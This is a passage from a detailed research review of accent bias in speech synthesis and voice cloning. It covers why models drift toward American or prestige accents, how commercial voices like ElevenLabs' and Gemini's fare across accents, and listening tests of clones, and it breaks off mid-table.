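The probability of Singapore English is 50/145, or about 34%. The clip has raised it from 5%, but American English is still more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the 34% would shrink to about 22%. These figures, like the 80/20 split, are illustrative. If a network has learned both accents well, the predictions that minimise its loss are the ones Bayes' rule gives, although the network doesn't carry out the calculation explicitly.

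With these prior odds, the clip would have to be more than 19 times as likely under Singapore English to make that accent the more probable one. A longer clip could provide enough evidence. For example, if a second clip of the same length were also ten times as likely under Singapore English, and independent of the first, the probability of that accent would rise to 84%. Real speech would add less evidence, because the same speaker's sounds repeat.

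The clip can also have too much influence. *Region-Aware Masking for Accent-Robust Cross-Lingual Text-to-Speech* (Li, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied cloning between languages, where the reference speaker uses one language and the model has to speak another. Native listeners rated the foreign accent of the output at 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5. The model had been trained to fill in hidden stretches of a recording from the surrounding speech, which was always in the same language, so the training never required it to remove an accent. Extra training on two languages, with different parts of the recordings hidden, lowered the rating to 0.5. Changing which parts were hidden reduced the perceived accent by 18% to 55% compared with the same extra training without that change. How strongly a model copies an accent therefore depends on the training task as well as on the mix of accents in the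 data.

### Dictionaries, timbre and codecs

Systems that take phonemes as input can acquire an American bias from the pronunciation dictionary. If a developer uses an American dictionary for every speaker, the network has to learn to leave the r in "car" silent for Londoners. It can learn this because Londoners drop r quite regularly unless a vowel follows. The vowel in "bath" is harder to learn because the dictionary gives it the same symbol as the vowel in "maths", but most Londoners pronounce the two differently. The network has to learn which words take which vowel, and it has few examples to learn from if the accent is rare in the training data.

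Chatterbox and CosyVoice 3 work from ordinary text and can still lose an accent, so the dictionary can't be the whole explanation. Developers can also keep phonemes and control the accent separately. *CrossAccent-TTS* (Annamdevula, Tatawat and colleagues, 2026) converts text to phonetic symbols but supplies the accent as a learned vector whose strength the user can adjust.

Cloning systems have a different problem with the speaker embedding, which is supposed to capture timbre but also captures some of the accent. Zhong, Richmond and colleagues attribute this to the fact that few people can speak consistently in several accents, so each voice in a dataset normally has only one. Without examples of the same timbre in two accents, the network has little basis for separating timbre from accent.

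Accent classifiers can confuse a speaker's voice with their accent. In one set of tests, a standard classifier choosing among 13 accents was right for 96% of clips from speakers it had trained on but only 43% of clips from new speakers, because it had largely memorised which voice had which accent. The researchers then compressed the accent information into 64 numbers, penalised the network when the speaker could be identified from those numbers, and made several smaller changes. The gap between familiar and new speakers fell from 53 percentage points to 6, mostly because accuracy on familiar speakers dropped to 62%. Accuracy on new speakers rose to 56%.

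If a Singaporean speaker's timbre resembles that of many American speakers in the training data, the speaker's embedding may be close to theirs, and the model may reproduce an American accent along with the timbre. Adding more speakers of the underrepresented accent would help much more than adding hours from the same few people.

Listeners also confuse timbre and accent, so it is hard to tell whether a system has separated them. Zhong, Ross and colleagues tested a system called SPARC, which rebuilds a recording from estimated movements of the speaker's mouth. Expert listening suggested that it mostly preserved the accent but damaged the timbre. Ordinary listeners were told to judge speaker similarity and accent similarity independently, but their ratings of the two for SPARC's output still correlated at 0.57.

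Some of the bias could come from the neural audio codec, a network that converts sound into compressed tokens and back. Many TTS models generate codec tokens, so a codec that handled an accent badly would limit every voice that used it. Developers often, but not always, train codecs mainly on English. *Dissecting Sensitivity to Training Language in Self-Supervised Speech Learning* (2026) classifies SpeechTokenizer, X-Codec and PAST as trained mainly on English, and DAC and EnCodec as trained on multilingual data. These classifications don't specify how much of the English was American.

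In *Probing Neural Audio Codecs with Speaker Traits and Speech Characteristics*, Lee, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 17 audio codecs that store sound in layers. The first layer gives a rough version, and each later layer corrects part of the remaining error. The researchers rebuilt recordings from one layer, then two, and so on, and compared an accent classifier's answers for these versions with its answers for the originals. On average, Irish and South African English needed more layers than the widely represented accents before the two sets of answers agreed almost as often as they did with all the layers. This could weaken an accent in synthesis, because speech models often generate the early layers separately from the rest.

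Lee and colleagues suspect that the codecs were trained on less speech in those accents, but they did not test this. The classifier may also have been trained on less speech in those accents, and it might need a more detailed signal to recognise them.

In *How Robust Are Neural Audio Codecs for African Speech?*, Okocha and Grant (2026) compressed and rebuilt African-accented conversations with the codec DAC, which raised the Whisper recogniser's word error rate from about 17.3% to 21.2%. After they adapted about 1% of DAC's parameters by training on 34.6 hours of African-accented speech, the error rate fell to 17.8%. The adaptation also lowered a second recogniser's error rate from 12.5% to 11.5%, close to its 11.4% on the uncompressed audio.

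The codec was evidently losing something that the additional data could restore. However, Okocha and Grant had no American comparison group, so the same amount of American conversation might have helped as much. Word error rate also doesn't measure accent, and a codec could lower it by making African speakers sound more American.

A badly trained codec is unlikely to be the main cause of flattening in general, because the best codecs in Huang and colleagues' listening test preserved accents almost as well as the original recordings. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, also found accent information in the internal representations of all four codecs they examined. But a language model still has to predict the right tokens, and it may fail to do so even if the codec can compress a Scottish recording.

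### Which component carries the accent

The best evidence suggests that a synthetic voice's accent comes from the speech tokens and the language model that predicts them, although this depends on how the developer made the tokens. In *Rethinking Discrete Speech Representation Tokens for Accent Generation*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined the tokens from one speaker's recording with the voice of another speaker with a different accent. If the tokens carry the accent, the output should have the first speaker's accent and the second speaker's timbre.

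The tokens came from HuBERT, a network that learns from unlabelled speech, and from a version of HuBERT trained further for speech recognition. The table shows how closely the output's accent matched each speaker's, measured by cosine similarity.

| Source of the tokens | Match with the speaker who supplied the tokens | Match with the speaker who supplied the voice |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, layer 9 of 24 | 0.954 | 0.823 |
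| HuBERT trained for recognition, layer 18 of 24 | 0.808 | 0.951 |

The accent came mainly from the tokens with the first kind of token, and mainly from the voice with the second. The two rows also differ in layer and in the number of possible tokens, but recognition training reduced accent information in the researchers' layer-by-layer comparison too. This makes sense, because a recogniser benefits from ignoring pronunciation differences that don't change the spelling.

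Zhong, Wang and colleagues had listeners from the speakers' own regions rate speech made with their layer 9 tokens and with the layer 18 tokens used in Vevo, an existing voice-conversion system. Using layer 9 instead of layer 18 raised accent ratings from 2.39 to 3.61 for speakers from the American Midwest, and from 3.16 to 3.59 for Scottish speakers. Similarity to the intended voice fell from 3.18 to 2.65, either because the layer 9 tokens also carried some of the original speaker's timbre or because listeners mistook a different accent for a different person.

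*TokAN* describes a related effect in accent conversion. Tokenizers that separate phonemes well tend to give accented and native versions of a sound the same token, so encoding and decoding speech already reduces the accent. It also reports that a tokenizer with only 32 tokens, which may be enough for native speech, loses too much of the content of L2 speech.

The CosyVoice models use tokens learned through speech recognition training, so the tokens of the reference clip may contain less evidence of the speaker's accent than the audio does. In the earlier illustration, if tokenizing the clip reduced the evidence for Singapore English from 10:1 to 3:1, the probability of that accent would fall from 34% to about 14%. Zhong, Wang and colleagues suggest that losing this information encourages systems to default to mainstream accents, but they did not test this.

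Kukanov and Chai's work on Singapore English supports the idea that the language model helps determine the accent. Their Chatterbox experiment is more informative than their informal comparison of the parts of CosyVoice 3, which relied on five clips. When they retrained Chatterbox's language model and left the decoder and voice encoder unchanged, accent similarity rose, even for speakers who were not in the training data. The decoder could therefore already produce more of the accent than it did with the original language model. They didn't retrain the decoder, so the experiment can't rule out that it also weakens accents.

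### How strong the causal case is

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains the same TTS model on different mixtures of accents while keeping the hours, number of speakers and sound quality constant. Without one, nobody can say how much an accent would improve if its share of the training data rose from 5% to 20%, for example. Similar controlled tests exist for speech recognition, including *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (2025), but their results may not carry over to speech synthesis.

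The closest comparisons in speech synthesis change several things at once. Wang, Song and Jha trained the same model on LibriTTS, Common Voice and GLOBE, but their naturalness and word error scores don't measure which accents it produced. Li Xinyuan and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of one model on Common Voice data that they had labelled in different ways, so both the labels and the amount of speech differed between copies.

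In *AccentBox*, Zhong, Richmond and colleagues trained a model on the clean part of LibriTTS-R, then fine-tuned copies of it on VCTK, which has 11 accents. They cloned the voices of nine new speakers, each with a different accent, and measured accent similarity with two of their classifiers.

| Training | Accent similarity, classifier A | Accent similarity, classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| LibriTTS-R only | 0.751 | 0.891 |
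| VCTK added, no accent information | 0.723 | 0.899 |
| VCTK added, with an accent label | 0.784 | 0.929 |
| VCTK added, with an accent vector | 0.804 | 0.934 |

Adding more varied speech without accent information made the accent match slightly worse on one measure and slightly better on the other. The same speech improved the match on both measures when the model also received an accent label or vector. Classifier A provides the fairer measure for the last row, because the accent vectors came from classifier B. The result fits the loss argument, in which a model that can't distinguish the accents learns a mixture of them. It also suggests that a more balanced dataset may do little by itself. But there were only nine speakers, and the fine-tuned models had 200,000 extra training steps as well as different data.

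Huang and colleagues offer indirect evidence that training data shapes a model's accent, but it is weaker than it first appears. Listeners who shared a speaker's accent rated the speech as more natural than other listeners did. This difference was statistically significant across all the clips, most of them synthetic or rebuilt by codecs, but not for the real recordings alone. Since most of the listeners were American, the researchers suggest that models trained mainly on US speech match American expectations. However, the difference was almost as large for the real recordings (0.12 points) as for all the clips (0.13), and probably missed significance only because there were far fewer real recordings.

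Recording quality is a plausible rival explanation. If the American speech in a dataset is clean and the Singapore speech is noisy, a model that has learned to produce clean speech may also produce an American accent, whatever the proportion of each in the data. Huang and colleagues used studio recordings from VCTK as reference clips, and many of the clones still scored well below the originals for accent. Noise in the reference clip therefore can't explain all of the flattening, but noise in the training data remains a possible cause.

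An accent's distance from American English probably matters too. A model trained mostly on American speech has little left to learn for a Canadian accent, however little Canadian speech its training data contains, but much more to learn for an Indian one. This could explain why the models in *Beyond Controllability* were generally better at British than South Asian accents, although Common Voice has about 130 labelled hours from each of England and India. The classifier recognised real South Asian speech better than any other accent, so it didn't cause the gap. But the models may also have been trained on other datasets with far more British speech, so the comparison can't separate the effect of an accent's distance from that of its share of the training data.

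Model size could also contribute, since a larger network has more capacity to represent rare accents. The seven models in that study had between 0.9 and 2.3 billion parameters. All produced North American English reliably, but most failed on several other accents. The models also differed in design and training data, and the study did not test much larger ones.

The accent classifiers may exaggerate the bias. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues mixed British and Spanish accents in one synthetic voice, the British accent dominated the classifier's results. They suspect this was partly because North American and British speech made up most of the classifier's own training data.

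Tokenizers trained for speech recognition are another problem for the view that unequal data causes accent bias, because they can remove an accent even if the dataset is perfectly balanced. Discarding the differences between American and Singapore English would still improve recognition if the training data contained equal amounts of each.

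## How commercial voice services perform across accents

Most people who use synthetic speech choose a ready-made voice from a list in an app. If they want an Indian or Australian accent, they rely on the company's label. Michel and colleagues tested whether listeners agree with such labels.

Researchers studied Speechify, whose app reads documents and web pages aloud, and ElevenLabs, which sells synthetic voices and voice cloning. In May 2024, ElevenLabs offered English voices under five accent labels (American, British, Australian, Indian and African), and Speechify had the same five among its options. The researchers ran two surveys of 250 people each, one on the companies' stock voices and one on clones, then interviewed 26 people about clones of their own voices.

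### Whether listeners recognised the accent

Participants in the first survey each listened to five stock voices labelled with their own accent, so Australians judged the "Australian" voices. They rated how each voice sounded and said which accent they thought the speaker identified with. The table shows how often their answers matched the company's label.

| Company's label | Speechify | ElevenLabs |
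|---|---|---|
| American | 98% | 100% |
| British | 90% | 82% |
| Australian | 81% | 0% |
| African | 78% | 10% |
| Indian | 67% | 12% |

American voices did best at both companies, followed by British voices. Across the other accents, Speechify's figures decline gradually, while ElevenLabs's drop to almost nothing. The averages across the five labels are 83% for Speechify and 41% for ElevenLabs.

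Chance can't explain gaps this large. If the 1,250 judgements were spread evenly across the ten cells of the table, each percentage would be based on about 125, and a figure such as 12% could be off by about six points either way because of sampling error. The small number of voices is a more serious limitation. Each person heard only five, so one or two badly labelled voices could account for much of a company's score for an accent, and other voices in the same catalogue might have done better.

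The breadth of the "African" label could explain some of the disagreement, since a Nigerian listener may reasonably hesitate to call a Kenyan accent their own. But Speechify reached 78% with the same label, so its breadth can't be the main reason ElevenLabs reached only 10%. ElevenLabs also scored zero on "Australian", a much narrower label.

The survey can't show what went wrong at ElevenLabs. Its model may have flattened a real Australian speaker's accent, or the company may have mislabelled a voice that never sounded Australian. More Australian training data might fix the model, but fixing the label only requires someone who knows the accent to listen to the catalogue.

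### Equal ratings for voices with the wrong accent

Ratings of naturalness and intelligibility did not differ significantly between accents, but this does not establish equal service. Many listeners who rated ElevenLabs' "Indian" voices thought the speaker was American or British. Their ratings show that those voices sounded natural and clear to Indian listeners, but provide very little information about how well ElevenLabs could synthesise Indian English, because few of the listeners thought they had heard it.

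Customers who pick an accent from a menu presumably want a voice that has the accent and also sounds natural. The chance of getting both is:

P(both) = P(right accent) × P(natural, given the right accent)

Suppose that 90% of listeners find each voice natural, regardless of accent. Using the ElevenLabs figures from the table, a customer would get both naturalness and the labelled accent from 90% of "American" voices (1.00 × 0.90), 74% of "British" ones, 11% of "Indian" ones and none of the "Australian" ones. At Speechify, the results would range from 88% for American to 60% for Indian. Replacing the 90% with another figure would leave the ratios between accents unchanged, as long as that figure was the same for every accent.

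The equal clarity ratings matter because a customer who only wants a recipe read out clearly may not mind that the "Indian" voice sounds American. Michel and colleagues cite earlier work in which people understood familiar accents more easily, so a mislabelled voice might have been harder for Indian listeners to follow, but the ratings showed no significant problem of that kind. However, the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't establish that there is none, and asking people how clear a voice is may miss small differences in listening effort.

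A different group of people also rated each accent, so one group's tendency to give generous scores could conceal a real difference in quality. Having everyone rate every accent creates another problem. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) compared native English speakers with Japanese raters. The native speakers were more inclined to give low scores to strongly accented speech, even when told to judge only how human it sounded. Most of the pronunciation and rhythm in the clips came from real people, so the native speakers were penalising features of human speech. Michel and colleagues reduced the risk of this kind of penalty by matching listeners to accents.

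Participants rated ElevenLabs' voices higher for quality than Speechify's, but ElevenLabs' accent labels matched what they heard only half as often as Speechify's did. They nearly always judged ElevenLabs' Indian, African and Australian labels to be wrong. Someone choosing between the two services on sound quality alone would therefore have picked the one whose accent labels listeners found less accurate.

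### Clones and the people they imitate

In the second survey, participants heard five pairs of clips, each with a recording of a real speaker and a clone of their voice. They judged how well the clone imitated the original's "speech style". The researchers call this measure accent mimicry accuracy. Speechify scored 69% and ElevenLabs 78.5%, and the scores were consistent across accents.

ElevenLabs did reasonably well at cloning speakers with accents that its stock voices had failed to convey. A clone follows a reference recording, while a stock voice has whatever accent the company selected or produced in advance. This suggests that the company's technology could reproduce these accents better than its stock voices did, and that its poor result in the first survey came partly from how it selected and labelled voices.

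The clone scores may overstate how well both services preserve accents, though. "Speech style" can include pace, pitch and mood as well as accent. Listeners find timbre and accent hard to separate, so they may rate a clone's accent too highly when its timbre is right. The participants in this survey also didn't know the speakers they were judging.

The interviews avoided that last difficulty because the 26 interviewees heard clones of themselves. Each listened to two recordings, each paired with its clone. One interviewee complained that a clone was "extremely typical" of how an Indian person speaks, and added, "It's not a representation of me." The second remark became the paper's title. Another said the clone sounded "more formal, more refined" than they did and had an accent they would aspire to have.

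The first clone seems to have exaggerated its speaker's accent into a stereotype, and the second seems to have moved its speaker towards a more prestigious accent. Averaging accent strength can hide both errors. If two speakers each have an accent strength of 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their clones come out at 8 and 2, each clone is three points off but the average is still 5. A single mimicry score would reflect that both clones are wrong, but not the direction of the error. A developer who responded by making every accent stronger would improve the second clone and make the first one worse.

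The interviewee with the refined clone was pleased with it, so satisfaction is a poor measure of accent fidelity. Other preferences had little to do with accent. In 66.7% of responses, interviewees preferred the clone from ElevenLabs, yet 52% favoured a clone that sounded robotic. Worry about misuse may explain some of this, since a robotic clone is hard to mistake for the person. One interviewee could think of uses for such a clone but said they wouldn't want to take part in any of them unless they became a con artist.

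Michel and colleagues also report that 53.8% of responses described American and British accents as the overwhelming standard for AI voices, to the exclusion of others. If each interviewee gave one response, that is 14 of the 26. One interviewee concluded from the choice of accents that the products were perhaps "not meant for us". Twenty-six people are too few to estimate how common such views are among customers, but the interviews revealed caricature as a kind of failure that the survey questions could not have detected.

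The figures cover voices that two companies sold in 2024, and may not reflect either company's current performance or that of the industry. The study did not include Google, Amazon or Microsoft. Because it used the companies' own five accent labels, it also could not show whether either service reproduces Scottish, Singaporean or Nigerian accents well.

### From a short list to accents on request

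Companies have since moved from short lists of labelled voices towards large libraries and voices that customers describe in words. Google launched Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS in April 2026. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS*, Meshram and Gubin (2026) emphasised its "audio tags", which are instructions for how the model should deliver a passage. eWeek's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS* reported that the model's English accents ranged from American styles to British ones such as Brixton, named after a London district, and Received Pronunciation (RP), the traditional prestige accent of England.

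Google DeepMind's *Speech generation* advertises thousands of ready-made voices in different accents, dialects and languages for the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS. Customers can also create a voice by describing its accent, age, pitch and texture. Google DeepMind doesn't break the total down by variety of English, so the ready-made voices could include hundreds of American ones and only a few Nigerian ones.

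Even a full breakdown would measure only availability. Google Cloud's voice catalogue for business customers lists each voice's language, language code, type, name and gender, along with an audio sample. The code can identify a country, as "af-ZA" does for Afrikaans in South Africa, but no field records whether people from that country recognise the accent. Measured by availability alone, ElevenLabs covered all five of its labels in 2024, including the one that none of its listeners agreed with.

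It is even harder to judge which accents a service offers when users request voices by describing them in words. A stock voice stays the same, so a company can check its accent once. A model that creates voices on request may respond to "a retired teacher from Lagos" with an American accent, or get the accent right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The open models in *Beyond Controllability* accepted requests for six accents and often failed to produce several of them.

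Google DeepMind has published some scores for the commercial equivalents. They come from the Voice Design Benchmark, which the voice technology company Hume AI created to test systems that generate voices from descriptions. Inworld, the third company in the table, also sells synthetic voices.

| Score | Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS | ElevenLabs Voice Design v3 | Inworld Voice Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| English overall | 71.4 | 70.8 | 69.8 |
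| Voice qualities | 74.6 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| Accents | 60.8 | 45.4 | 35.8 |

The three systems' overall scores are within 1.6 points of each other, but their accent scores span 25 points. ElevenLabs scored slightly higher than Google for voice qualities and 15 points lower for accents. As in the 2024 survey, systems of similar general quality differed widely in how well they handled accents, and a customer could not have seen this from the overall scores.

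The benchmark suggests that ElevenLabs still handles accents less well than Google, but it can't show how much either company has improved since 2024. Google DeepMind doesn't state which accents the benchmark covers or how a score of 60.8 translates into successful requests. A system could reach that score by doing moderately well on every accent, or by doing very well on British and American ones and badly on the rest. Google also selected these results to promote its own product.

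### What the newer listening tests measure

Hume AI has published a much larger test in full, but it leaves out regional English accents. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) collected 785,679 ratings of synthetic speech from 31 configurations of commercial and open systems, including Eleven v3, the successor to ElevenLabs' 2024 models. Listeners judged acting, expressiveness, stability of the speaker's identity, accuracy with items such as drug names, and several other qualities.

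The speech synthesis tests covered accent only when a voice switched languages. Native speakers of German, Spanish, French, Italian or Japanese judged whether a phrase in their language sounded native. This task and one on English words with two pronunciations, such as "lead", together made up about 18% of the ratings. The researchers tested a range of English accents only as input to speech recognisers.

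The study's design would make it hard to learn much about regional accents from the results. Ayllon and colleagues generally used each company's default voice, one of possibly thousands. For the main English tests they recruited native speakers in the US, Britain and Canada. If the tests had included Indian or Nigerian voices, many of these listeners would have been unfamiliar with the accent, and raters tend to confuse a strong accent with unnatural speech when they don't know the accent.

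Menta (2026), in *PSP*, tested Eleven v3's accent in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil by using software to compare its speech with recordings of native speakers. One measure covered retroflex consonants, which English lacks and which speakers make by curling back the tip of the tongue. The software judged that Eleven v3 got all of these consonants right in Hindi but replaced 40% of them in Telugu with the nearest non-retroflex consonant.

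That 40% may not indicate a serious failure, because the software also reported apparent error rates of 43% to 86% for native Telugu and Tamil speakers across its measures of individual sounds. Menta therefore uses such figures for those two languages only to rank systems against each other. The results for intonation and rhythm are more convincing. On a measure of distance from native speech, real Telugu recordings scored 5, two systems designed for Indian languages scored 10 and 11, and Eleven v3 scored 154. Eleven v3's pitch range was 40% narrower than that of native speakers, which made it sound flat.

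The comparison used only ten sentences per language and was somewhat unfair to ElevenLabs. Menta tested that company's general default voice, but used Cartesia voices made for each language. A Telugu voice from the ElevenLabs library might have done much better. The results don't show how Eleven v3 would handle Telugu-accented English, but they do show that a current commercial voice can pronounce words recognisably and still get the intonation wrong.

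Other tests ask listeners only which voice they prefer. Askable Labs, part of a company that runs market research interviews, took 100 clips from real interviews and had synthetic voices speak the same lines. Mitchell (2026), in *AI voices beat humans on emotion in Askable benchmark*, reports that in the first round, 300 people in Australia, New Zealand, Britain and the US each compared 15 pairs without knowing which voice was which. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash came first with an Elo score of 1101, and the human recordings came second with 1045.

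Elo scores, which come from chess, convert into the chance that one competitor beats another. On the usual scale, where d is the difference between the scores, the chance is:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Gemini's rating lead of 56 points means that listeners would choose it over the real speaker about 58% of the time. By October, Askable Labs' *voice preference eval* had added eight more models, and it ranked eight of the 17 above the human recordings. According to Askable Labs, this was because listeners liked the crisp sound of the synthetic voices and disliked the background noise, hesitations and "unfamiliar accents" in the real ones.

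A synthetic voice can therefore rank above a real person's partly because its accent is more familiar. That is reasonable if a company wants the most popular voice for listeners in those four countries. But a provider that used this ranking to choose its voices would disfavour accents the raters didn't know, and its voices would rank higher as a result.

### Regional voices in Gemini

In November 2026, Google added 66 regional voices to Gemini on Android and iOS (Joshi, 2026, *Regional voices are rolling out in the Gemini app*), the largest recent addition of regional accents to a mainstream assistant. The voices cover seven language variants: US, UK and Indian English, Hindi, Brazilian Portuguese, Indonesian and Korean (Keverenge, 2026, *Google expands Gemini’s voice options with 66 new regional accents*).

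Hall (2026), in *Wey aye, man*, counts ten voices for UK English, while Keverenge counts slightly more. They include Geordie (Newcastle), Scouse (Liverpool), Brummie (Birmingham), Scottish, Welsh, Northern Irish, a modern form of RP, and Multicultural London English, which developed among young people in the city's diverse neighbourhoods. In the 2024 study, most of these accents would have been grouped under the single label "British". A person in Liverpool can now have an assistant that is at least meant to sound local.

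The new voices extend the range within three varieties of English but add no other varieties. None of the 66 is for Australian English or any African variety, the two labels with the lowest agreement at ElevenLabs in 2024, and none is for Singapore English. Indian English is included, which matters because it scored low at both companies, but the label again groups together the speech of people whose first languages may be as different as Hindi and Tamil.

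Keverenge reports that Google adjusted pronunciation, pitch and rhythm with the help of native speakers, aiming for natural speech without exaggerated regional features. Google describes the result as tuned for "subtle, natural rhythms and everyday clarity". This should reduce the risk of the caricature that Michel and colleagues' interviewee complained about, but it could also make a Geordie voice so mild that someone from Newcastle hears it as only vaguely northern. Only listeners from the region could judge whether the voice is natural or too mild, and Google's announcement included no results from such a test.

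A voice also has to keep its accent throughout a conversation. Keverenge notes that Gemini has had trouble keeping to one accent, and that Google has not confirmed whether the update fixes this. A short sample in the settings menu could therefore sound right even if the accent drifts after several minutes.

Google doesn't label the voices by region, and users who ask Gemini which accent it is using don't get a useful answer, so they have to play the samples and guess. Without labels, there can't be a mismatch between a voice's label and the accent listeners hear, as there was at ElevenLabs. Researchers who wanted to repeat the 2024 survey on these voices would first have to learn from Google which accent each one is supposed to have.

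## How well voice cloning keeps a speaker's accent

A cloned voice should have the accent of one particular person, whereas a stock voice could accurately be labelled "Scottish" with either a Glasgow or an Aberdeen accent. In 2024, Zhong, Richmond and colleagues drew attention to cloning systems that produce speech in a different accent from the recording they are given, a problem they called accent mismatch, or hallucination.

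### How a fair test works

To test whether a clone of a woman from Glasgow has kept her accent, a researcher can record her saying the same sentence as the clone and play both versions to listeners. The cloning system never receives this recording, so it can't copy the pronunciation from it. It is simpler to compare the clone with the reference recording, which the system used to clone her voice, but this is a worse test because the two contain different words. If the reference recording has no word like "car", for example, listeners can't compare how she and the clone pronounce an r after a vowel.

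Listeners who rate accents should come from the speaker's region. Someone from Ohio might accept a voice as Scottish when a Glaswegian would notice several wrong vowels. Zhong, Ross and colleagues raise this objection to the accent ratings that Huang and colleagues collected, because most of the listeners were American and nobody had established how well they knew the other accents.

Even with the right listeners, an accent score of 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5 is hard to interpret. The clone may have the wrong accent, or the listeners may be strict or dislike anything that sounds artificial. Comparing the clone with another artificial recording that keeps the speaker's pronunciation helps to separate these explanations. SPARC, the system that rebuilds speech from estimated mouth movements, can produce such a recording because it starts from the woman's real recording of the test sentence,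 whereas a cloning system has only the text and a clip of her saying something else. If the same listeners gave SPARC's version a 4 and the clone a 2.5, their strictness could not explain the gap.

New recordings also make a test fairer. Many models may have trained on public corpora such as VCTK, and a model could clone a voice from its training data better than a new customer's.

### Scottish and Australian voices

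Zhong, Ross and colleagues combined all of these precautions. They recorded a man and a woman each from Scotland and Australia, reading two passages that phoneticians use to compare varieties of English. They then cloned each voice with two open systems, F5-TTS and MaskGCT, a larger model that generates speech by filling in masked tokens. Both had achieved top results for speaker similarity in an earlier comparison. The reference recording came from one passage and the test sentences from the other.

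For each voice, the researchers recruited 15 people from the speaker's region. Each person heard 50 pairs of clips, 20 from each cloning system and 10 from SPARC, and rated speaker similarity and accent similarity separately. They also marked the parts of words where the accents differed. The researchers then excluded 13 people who had marked unusually few or unusually many differences, or whose speaker and accent ratings were identical in more than 80% of trials. This left 47 listeners and 200 pairs of clips. The table shows the average accent scores.

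| Speaker | F5-TTS | MaskGCT | SPARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottish woman | 1.98 | 2.54 | 3.91 |
| Scottish man | 2.06 | 2.48 | 3.57 |
| Australian woman | 3.14 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Australian man | 2.81 | 3.16 | 3.10 |

When given a Scottish recording, F5-TTS and MaskGCT largely failed to carry its accent over to new sentences. Their clones of both Scottish speakers scored more than a point below SPARC's versions. The margins of error are under 0.2, and the same people rated all three systems for a given voice, so neither chance nor strict listeners can explain the gap.

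The Australian scores are harder to interpret because SPARC did no better than the clones. SPARC's speaker similarity score for the Australian woman was only 1.14, so listeners evidently thought it sounded like somebody else. This probably lowered their accent ratings too. The same listeners marked fewer specific pronunciation differences in SPARC's speech (15.9% of word parts) than in speech from F5-TTS (18.0%) or MaskGCT (20.1%). SPARC may therefore have kept her accent better than its score of 2.77 suggests, but without a reliable comparison recording, nobody can tell how much of the accent the clones lost.

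The marks show where accents differ more reliably than how much they differ. The 50 pairs contained 1,035 word parts, or about 21 per pair, and the researchers encouraged listeners to mark between three and seven in most cases. Anyone who followed this advice would mark between 14% and 34% of the parts, whatever the size of the difference, and all the averages were between 16% and 24%. F5-TTS's clones of the Australian and Scottish men had nearly the same share of marks (22.1% and 22.7%), although their accent scores differed by 0.75 points. Listeners also agreed only modestly on which parts to mark, though most noticed words such as "futile", which the speaker and the clone pronounced differently.

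The study doesn't show that cloning works better for Australians than for Scots, because it had only two speakers per accent and different people rated each voice. It also had no American group, so it can't show whether Americans would have received more accurate clones. Listeners didn't rate a second genuine recording of each sentence by the same speaker, so it isn't clear what score a perfect clone would have received.

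### Clones of L2 speakers

Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer*, tested many more people, all L2 speakers living in the United States. The 86 speakers had 22 language backgrounds and rated the strength of their own accents at an average of 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Each read a nine-sentence passage. The researchers used one sentence as the reference recording and had the clone say the next, so they could compare it with the speaker's own recording of that sentence. They tested ElevenLabs v3 and two open systems, Chatterbox and Coqui XTTS.

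The 177 listeners were Americans whose only language was English. They heard real and cloned clips in random order, without knowing which were which, and rated how much each one sounded like a native English speaker. They rated the clones significantly higher than the real recordings. An accent classifier also labelled more of the clones than of the originals as American, British, Canadian, Australian or New Zealand English, including every XTTS clone.

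The classifier result would be weak evidence on its own. It came from CommonAccent, the least accurate of the three classifiers that Tseng and colleagues compared. Zhong, Richmond and colleagues also found that the same speakers appeared in its training and test data, so its published accuracy was probably too high. A classifier like this could mistake the clean sound of a synthetic voice for a mainstream accent. The human listeners are unlikely to have made exactly the same mistake, so their agreement with the classifier is more convincing than either result alone.

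Listeners may have rated the clones as more native partly because the clones read more fluently. Zhou and colleagues removed clips with misread words, but a careful L2 reader can still sound hesitant. The study had no L1 speakers for comparison. Cloning a hesitant American reader would show how much fluency alone raises the rating, though that speaker's original rating might already be close to the maximum.

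Two further experiments suggest that the systems change voices in a consistent direction. Longer reference recordings, averaging 37 seconds, produced the same changes in style as the shorter ones, so a lack of evidence about the speaker is probably not the main cause. The researchers also used Chatterbox to clone 43 voices, then clone the clones, for 50 rounds. The voices moved in a common direction and became more alike, whereas random errors alone would have left the average voice close to where it began. The radius of a sphere drawn around all their audio vectors shrank by about 8%, from 366 to 336. These vectors reflect the whole sound of a voice, so the experiment can't show how much of the movement was due to accent.

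Even a single round of cloning made speakers harder to tell apart. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify which of the 43 people was speaking. It was right for 85% of the real recordings, but one trained and tested on clones was right for only 53%. Losing a distinctive accent would contribute to this drop, but so would losing a distinctive pitch or pace.

### Results by accent in a larger benchmark

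*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 18 open voice-cloning models cope with difficult conditions, and adds results for four more. One part breaks the scores down by accent, using 40 speakers from VCTK. It includes American speakers, unlike the Scottish and Australian test, but does not measure accent similarity.

The accent groups are small. Australian, British, New Zealand and Welsh have one speaker each, and the other eight accents have two to six, about 4.5 on average. "British" is a separate group from "English", "Scottish" and "Northern Irish".

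The table compares three of the larger accent categories across five models that got no more than 3% of words wrong in any of these categories. Speaker similarity is the cosine described earlier. Spectral distance, formally called mel-cepstral distortion, measures how far the clone's frequency patterns are from those of a real recording of the same sentence, after a program lines the two up in time. A lower number is better.

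| Model | Speaker similarity: American | Scottish | Indian | Spectral distance: American | Scottish | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FishSpeech | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 4.01 | 4.39 | 5.03 |
| Fish Audio S2 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 4.72 | 4.79 | 6.60 |
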